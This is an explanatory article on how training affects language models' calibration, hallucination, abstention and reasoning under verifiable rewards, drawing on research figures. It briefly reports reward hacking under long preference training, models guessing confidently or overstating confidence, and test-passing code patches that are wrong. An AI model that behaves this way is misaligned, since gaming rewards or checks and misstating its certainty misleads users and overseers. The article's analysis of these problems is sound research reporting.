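A model's confidence can be calibrated without being much use. If the model gets 70 per cent of questions right and states 70 per cent confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but the user can't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore often report a second figure, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and 1 if every correct answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

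Researchers can measure a model's confidence by taking the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, or by asking it to write down a percentage. A model may look calibrated by one method and overconfident by the other.

### GPT-4 before and after feedback

Pretraining favours calibrated token probabilities because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence, one word comes next 70 per cent of the time and another word 30 per cent of the time. A model that gives the first word 90 per cent has an average loss of 0.76, while a model that gives it 70 per cent has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a well-trained base model should have little error that could be reduced by simply scaling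 some of its probabilities up or down. If such scaling would lower the loss, training still has room for improvement.

GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options with how often those options were correct. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model.

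Even perfectly accurate feedback could make a model overconfident. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, each with the same two possible answers, and the first answer is right for 60 per cent of them. The base model is calibrated, so it gives that answer a probability of 60 per cent. Training then awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the first answer averages 0.6 points and the second 0.4. With a β of 10, the odds of the first answer rise by a factor of exp(10 × 0.2), or 7.4, and its probability becomes 92 per cent. The model now scores more points because it gives the first answer more often, but that answer is still right only 60 per cent of the time, so its token probability no longer indicates how likely it is to be right.

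*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, had reported a similar change. Large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but a model looked overconfident after RLHF. The researchers largely corrected this by dividing the logarithms of the model's probabilities by 2.5 for every question, then converting the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. With two possible answers, this turns 97 per cent into 80 and 73 per cent into 60. The adjustment never changes which answer is most probable, so its success suggests that feedback training had exaggerated the model's confidence but kept much of the information about which answers were doubtful.

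Results for written percentages are mixed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the percentages RLHF models wrote were better calibrated than the same models' token probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models still overstated their confidence when they put it into words.

### Truthful comparisons can teach false probabilities

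Ratings can make a model overconfident because raters like assertive answers. But comparisons can distort a model's probabilities even when the judge never makes a mistake.

Suppose a ball rolls along a track and stops at each end half the time. A judge sees where the ball stopped, compares two of three positions (the two ends and the middle), and prefers the one nearer to the ball.

| Positions compared | Winner if the ball stopped left | Winner if the ball stopped right |
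|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Left | Right |
| Left and middle | Left | Middle |
| Middle and right | Middle | Right |

Comparisons between any two of the three positions split 50–50, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three equal scores. Suppose a developer uses its formula to fit a model's probabilities, treating one outcome's chance of beating another as its share of their combined probability. The best fit then gives each position a probability of one third, even the middle, where the ball never stops. Collecting more comparisons only brings the model closer to that figure.

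The distortion also occurs when the two ends aren't equally likely. If the ball stops at the left 70 per cent of the time and at the right 30 per cent, and the judge sees each pair equally often, the fit gives about 53 per cent to the left, 30 to the middle and 17 to the right.

Anyone who knows the judge's rule can work out the correct probabilities from the comparisons. The left end beats the middle only when the ball stops at the left, so in the first case an even split means that the left has a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, the right end also has a probability of one half, so the middle has a probability of zero. The Bradley-Terry fit does not recover these probabilities because it counts a win as evidence that an outcome is common, when an outcome can also win just by being closer to what happened.

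*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a simulation. A robot arm pushes a small cube towards a goal, past a protected object. A language model reads a description of the layout and the push, and assigns probabilities to 12 outcomes. Each outcome specifies where the cube ends up, whether it falls, and whether there is contact with the protected object. The nine outcomes that involve a fall or contact count as hazards.

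The description leaves out the friction, the delay in the robot's controls and small errors in the stated gap between objects. For each situation, the researchers ran the simulation with 80 combinations of these hidden quantities, so they knew how often each outcome occurred. They first trained the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on these frequencies. On layouts outside the training data, its estimate of the total probability of a hazard was off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

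They then continued training with comparisons. Each time, the simulation produced an outcome, and a programmed judge picked the nearer of two candidate outcomes. The table shows how much probability the model placed, after 64 comparisons or outcomes per situation, on outcomes that none of the 80 cases produced. Where there are two figures, the researchers ran the training twice with different feedback.

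| Further training | Probability on outcomes that did not occur (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Comparisons, fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula | 39.0 and 43.1 |
| The same comparisons, fitted with the judge's rule | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| The outcomes themselves | 0.4 |
| The judge's rule, with outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions | 1.1 |

The model in the last row had nothing new to learn, so it serves as a check for drift. It barely moved, so further training alone can't explain the shift. The comparisons can't explain it either, because the method that used the judge's rule learned from the same ones. Before training, the researchers calculated that the Bradley-Terry fit should end with 37.9 points in the wrong place. The actual figure was 33 to 43 points, with between 16 and 1,024 comparisons per situation.

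The model still picked the most likely outcome in about 94 per cent of situations, compared with 95 per cent before. The misplaced probability was spread over the other outcomes. Four of these were physically impossible, because the cube would have both dropped below the table top and ended up on the table. The others didn't occur in the 80 cases but might occur with values that the researchers hadn't tried. A finer grid of 252 cases reduced the misplaced probability to 34 and 37 points. Removing the four impossible outcomes and retraining still left the Bradley-Terry model about 29 points worse than the one that used the judge's rule.

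Decisions suffered less, and how much depended on the circumstances. The robot pushed only if the model put the probability of a hazard at 23 per cent or less, a limit chosen to suit the model before feedback. After Bradley-Terry training, the robot wrongly held back in about 13 per cent of situations, up from 1.7 per cent. Compared with the method that used the judge's rule, the average loss per decision was 3.2 per cent of the value of a successful push, and 1.3 to 1.8 per cent in situations outside the training set. Choosing a new limit removed the loss, but that requires the true frequencies, which developers often lack when they turn to comparisons. Without the impossible outcomes, the average loss was about 0.6 per cent, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. When a hazard did nine times as much harm as a success did good, the exaggerated risk led to better decisions than the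 method that used the judge's rule, at this amount of feedback.

This result comes from one small model on one task, with one judge whose rule the researchers knew. Developers rarely know exactly how people choose between answers, so they can't simply switch to the method that worked. Ordinary RLHF also differs in that it uses comparisons to rank answers rather than to estimate how often events occur. The result matters most if someone trains a model on which of two predictions was closer and then treats its probabilities as forecasts. Shi and colleagues show that even a very large number of these comparisons, fitted in the usual way, may not reveal how often either outcome happens.

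### Why right-or-wrong marks reward guessing

A success-or-failure judgement avoids the problem with near misses, since an answer earns nothing for being close. But the usual marking scheme gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

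Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models still produce hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, after training meant to prevent them. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors begin in pretraining, even if the text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, it is calibrated, but almost any date it writes will be wrong. They prove a lower limit on such errors under simplified conditions. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The number that appear once indicates how many are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to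 Alan Turing. If a butterfly collector has seen many species only once, there are probably many she hasn't seen yet.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but only if abstaining scores better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is how sure a model should be before it answers. A guess then earns, on average,

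p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent requires 3 (as in the example of Goldberg's scheme), and 90 per cent requires 9.

The researchers also want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, but one about how many people a lift can carry might be dangerous, so no single confidence threshold suits every question. If the prompt gives the penalty, the same model can adjust how readily it guesses.

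### How often recent models guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the article accompanying the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of questions. The last two show those results rescored with a penalty, although the models were not told of any penalty when they answered.

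| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses their ranking. Both scores are then below zero, so each model would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

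Models can respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers, but those tested so far don't respond enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the prompt described stricter scoring. Yet under penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

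The researchers then tried a simple remedy. The model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary marking, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

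Evidence on newer models is thinner. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. This was the highest score on the test at the time. When the model didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. If this second-hand account is accurate, more than a third of all its responses were wrong. A model can therefore know more than its predecessors and still be poor at recognising what it doesn't know.

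Training a model to reason before it answers has had inconsistent effects. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The later o4-mini hardly ever declined. In a 2025 study reviewed by Damani and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining. Mei and colleagues found that longer reasoning could increase overconfidence, but that models could improve their calibration by examining their own reasoning.

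### Is the marking scheme to blame?

The calculation about guessing is correct, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from public tests. A test changes a model only if developers train on its marks or use its results to choose data, methods or models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this throughout their work. In their 2025 paper, they found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. This shows that the incentive to guess exists, but the paper doesn't compare models developed under different marking schemes, so it doesn't measure how much less a model would guess if the tests changed.

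A developer can also penalise errors in its own training without waiting for anyone to change a public test. The usual tests don't force developers to build models that always guess. GPT-5-thinking-mini, for example, abstained from half the questions on SimpleQA, although the test's accuracy score gives no credit for abstaining. But these tests do make a model that abstains look worse on a leaderboard, and the proposal to add penalties to well-known tests is meant to fix that.

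Human ratings may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists raters' preference for confident, fluent answers as a cause of hallucination, alongside right-or-wrong marking. A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was false, or only that the user wanted more than an honest "I don't know". In *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Parris suggests that combining such different complaints into one number may discourage models from showing doubt. He proposes a separate score for admitting uncertainty but hasn't tested it.

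Another difficulty is that an answer may be partly right, or wrong by a little or a lot. A biography with one wrong date is different from one that is invented throughout, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" ignore this. A model can also express doubt by giving a less precise answer instead of abstaining. If it is unsure of the exact date, it could say "sometime in autumn", which might be true and useful.

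Better search tools and more knowledge would reduce the number of questions on which a model has to guess, but they wouldn't change the incentive to guess on the rest. Some questions have no available answer, and the usual scoring still favours guessing when a search finds nothing.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A penalty for errors teaches a model whether to answer at a given confidence threshold. To teach it how sure to be, a developer can also score a confidence q, between 0 and 1, that the model states with its answer. A suitable score is the one Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty is (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

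Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by outputting the true probability. For an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model outputs 70 per cent, 0.25 if it outputs 90 per cent, and 0.30 if it outputs 100 per cent.

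The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the distance between q and a, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70 per cent and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the model would do best by exaggerating its confidence.

Training on the squared-error penalty alone has a flaw, however. A model could give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero, and receive no penalty at all. Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding a point for a right answer:

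reward = a − (q − a)²

If the model states its true confidence, its average reward is p − p × (1 − p), or p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. A deliberate error earns 0, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right earns 0.25, and one with a 70 per cent chance earns 0.49. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A logarithmic penalty also favours stating true confidence, but when combined with the extra point for a right answer, it can make a deliberate error more rewarding than an honest answer. With natural logarithms, an honest answer at 50 per cent would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberate error would earn 0.

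The squared-error reward is related to the penalties for guessing. Awarding t points for "I don't know" and none for an error gives a model the same reason to abstain as a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. Suppose an examiner picks t at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Its average score over all thresholds is q + (1 − q²)/2 if its answer is right and (1 − q²)/2 if it is wrong. Both averages equal (1 + reward)/2, with the reward as defined above. Training on that reward is therefore equivalent to training for every threshold at once.

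### Training with the squared-error reward

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make the answers uncertain. They trained one version of the model on right-or-wrong marks and another on the new reward. They then tested both on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

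| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tests (%) | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong marks | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Marks and squared error | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The base model's large error doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result, because Damani and colleagues measured the percentages the model wrote, while GPT-4's figures came from token probabilities. Pretraining does little to train a model to write an accurate percentage about its own answer.

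Right-or-wrong marks reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because more of the answers were right. The model was wrong on 37 per cent of the questions, and its calibration error was 0.37, the error it would have had if it had stated full confidence in every answer. The same was true on the other tests, where it was wrong 46 per cent of the time. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (0.50, compared with 0.69 for the new reward on HotpotQA). The marks did not depend on stated confidence, so they did not reward the model for making it informative.

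Telling a model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less than changing the reward. For the model trained on right-or-wrong marks, this instruction reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

Better confidence estimates can also improve the answers. Sampling several responses to a question and weighting each one's vote by its stated confidence produced the right answer more often than a simple majority vote did.

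Calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the error of 0.21 was about half that of the base model but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right, so its confidence in them added up to more than 100 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on mathematics. They first fine-tuned one version on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This improved its calibration on other subjects, but its accuracy there fell to 44 per cent, compared with 51 per cent without the examples.

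Other researchers are developing the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines right-or-wrong marks with the squared-error penalty, to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the squared-error penalty with a reward that uses entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over possible answers.

All of these scores calibrate a model to the marks it receives, which may not match the truth. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are right, and human raters accept all of those and 65 per cent of the wrong ones, which is the share of wrong answers Wen's evaluators accepted on the reading task after training. The raters then approve 86 per cent of the answers. A model that can't tell which answers they will approve gets the best squared-error score by stating 86 per cent confidence in each, and it looks perfectly calibrated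 when judged by their marks. Damani and colleagues avoided this by having a program compare each answer with a known correct answer.

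## What do right-or-wrong checks teach that ratings do not?

A program that compares answers with a known solution marks a wrong answer as wrong even if it is flattering. Developers use such automatic checks on a large scale to train models in mathematics and programming, where a correct answer is often easy to recognise but hard to find. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Like a preference rating, a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, but it depends on whether the answer passes the check, not on whether anyone likes it. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

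### One step of training

The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program marks each one. The training algorithm then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. A widely used version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO turns each mark into an advantage, which compares a solution with the others in its group:

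advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the two right solutions and lowers that of the tokens in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. Other groups of eight give:

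| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of a right solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every solution gets the same mark. If the model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

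GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so a right answer also reinforces any unnecessary steps in its solution. But useful steps appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, so they become more likely over many groups. GRPO also limits each update. Once a token has become, say, 20 per cent more likely than before the update, raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

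### What DeepSeek achieved

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a base model, without written examples or human ratings. A program checked final math answers against an answer key and ran code against tests. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million solutions in all. At one bit each, the correctness marks held at most about 670 kilobytes of information, nearly nine times the upper limit for InstructGPT's rankings.

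The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number. The average human competitor scored well below that. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers, the model's score rose to 86.7 per cent. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it rechecked its work and tried other approaches more often.

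The model received no examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning, but its pretraining data probably included some. DeepSeek acknowledges that the data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, which its checks did not penalise. The company added written examples and further rounds of training to produce DeepSeek-R1. The last round combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. The table shows that round's effect on the AIME, on SimpleQA's short factual questions, and on two tests in which an AI judge compares answers.

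| Test | R1-Zero (%) | Before the last round (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judge's preference) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (judge's preference) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero almost matched the finished model in mathematics without any preference data, whereas the later stages greatly improved the scores that depend on a judge's preferences. On factual questions, the finished model did no better than R1-Zero. The last round mixed both kinds of reward, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either. DeepSeek also trained the reward model for helpfulness on comparisons made by another of its models, not by people. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

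### How many attempts does the base model need?

An increase from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent looks like a new ability. But the reweighting argument suggests that reinforcement learning can only make more frequent what the base model already does occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

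pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model finds a solution in 1 per cent of attempts, it has about a 92 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256).

| Chance of success per attempt (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 23 |
| 1 | 15 | 92 |
| 10 | 81 | almost 100 |

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. Its average pass@1 is 15.5 per cent and its average pass@256 is 96 per cent. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent but reduces it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and average pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

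Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

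The base model could solve almost all the AIME problems that the trained model could. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that test covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do. They contrast this with distillation, which trains a model to imitate long worked solutions from a stronger model. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which makes sense because a worked solution contains far more information than a right-or-wrong mark.

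Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest questions they had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model had one for 23. The AIME sample was too small to support much of a conclusion. The programming results are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

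### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could change the result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, reports that it can. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model outperformed its starting model at many values of k, and solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank, as in Yue's experiments. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so this was not a test of reinforcement learning on an ordinary base model.

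*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pass@256 falls because the model keeps practising problems it can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100 per cent. Further training on that problem can hardly raise it, but can still make the model's solutions more alike and so reduce its chances on other problems. In the paper's experiment, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth rounds of training on the same problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

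The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no successes to reinforce, this training could only make failed solutions less likely, yet it raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. During ordinary training, the model also became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it stopped solving a larger number. This is good evidence that training can produce real gains even when the total number of solvable problems falls. The base model may still have had some chance on the newly solved problems, since a solution with a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt fails to appear in 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time.

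The checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning directly from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model when supervised fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. That can't fully explain the earlier results, because Yue's mathematics experiments also used no supervised fine-tuning.

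### Combining known skills

A cleaner test uses skills that researchers taught the model. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model first learned a set of functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string, and another might double each letter. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to apply one function to the result of another, including in combinations it had not seen. The model could also chain more functions than it had practised, and it applied the skill to a different task whose basic steps it already knew. Training on the same data by predicting the next token produced none of these results.

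Results were similar for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 to make 22. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with unfamiliar arrangements of the steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second could not be solved without the answer to the first. Training on these pairs rather than on separate problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion.

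However, models cannot always combine the skills they learn. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69 per cent on single mathematical skills, but the gains did not reliably extend to combinations. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials did not help with problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

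Even if training only makes each step more reliable, it can let a model solve much longer problems. Suppose a base model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. It would complete a 20-step solution in 1.2 per cent of attempts, which gives it about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). It would complete a 60-step solution only about once in 650,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98 per cent, the model would complete the 20-step solution in 67 per cent of attempts and the 60-step solution in 30 per cent. Judged by pass@256, the model would seem to have gained almost nothing on the shorter problem but a new ability on the longer one, although both results come from the same improvement in per-step reliability.

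### Gains from random marks

Some models improve even when their rewards don't depend on their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

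Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the limit GRPO places on how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 2 per cent can rise only to 2.4 per cent before the limit applies. A token at 85 per cent can never rise far enough to reach the limit, because a 20 per cent increase would take it above 100 per cent. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit stops more of the rises in rare tokens, so habits that are already common become more common. Qwen often reasoned by writing code without running it, and under random rewards the share of answers that did this grew from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent.

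Memorisation may also contribute. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 55 per cent of MATH-500's problems when given 60 per cent of each problem's text, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct only 4 per cent. On a test that Qwen could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) offers an explanation for gains that extend beyond memorised tests.

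The prompt can also affect the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the results. The prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. A rise in a model's score after training on correct marks is therefore not enough to show that the marks taught it anything. Researchers also need to train the same model on random marks and compare the results.

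### The dispute in late 2026

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes during training by combining a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained with GRPO. At each step, both models read the same unfinished solution. The base model wrote the next token unless the trained model favoured a different one, in which case the researchers used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but this recovered 90 per cent of its advantage over the base model on 120 AIME problems.

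| Source of the solution | Right on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, using the base model's favourite token where the two models differ | 14.7 |
| Base model, using the trained model's favourite token where they differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered about a third of the gain, which is hard to explain as new mathematical knowledge. Most of the gain, though, came from later choices that the base model would not usually have made. The researchers also tried favouring solutions that already had high probability under the base model. This helped on easier problems but not consistently on the AIME, so in this case training did more than exaggerate the base model's preferences. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of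 the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, which suggests that training changed some useful choices but also removed some variety.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 at 13 points during training. They inserted errors into its arithmetic and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier did about equally well at every point, so training did not appear to improve how the model represented such errors. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. Pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, but that test used only 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three more problems solved.

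These results fit the view that short training runs on small models mainly change which of their existing methods the models use. The experiments on combined skills are the best evidence that training can do more than this. Neither group of results provides much evidence about the strongest models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

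Leading commercial models now solve math problems far harder than those on the AIME, and OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The major American developers have not released the base models behind their leading systems, so outsiders can't count how many attempts those base models would need to solve the same problems. They also can't separate the effect of automatic checks from the effects of larger models, better pretraining text, worked examples, or more computing time for each answer.

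### What a check certifies

Checking a final answer shows only whether it matches the key. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and a program that reads only the answer gives him full marks. Training on such checks can likewise reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to lead to the right answer.

For code, the check shows only that a program passed the particular tests used. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of programming problems, accepted 15.3 per cent of the sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Researchers also looked for loopholes in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. For 28.5 per cent of the tasks they sampled, they found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

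Formal proofs meet a higher standard because a proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, certifies that the conclusion follows from the axioms and assumptions. But a person or a model still has to translate the problem into Lean's language, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful. One audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 possible defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. The auditors confirmed 398 of these defects mechanically.

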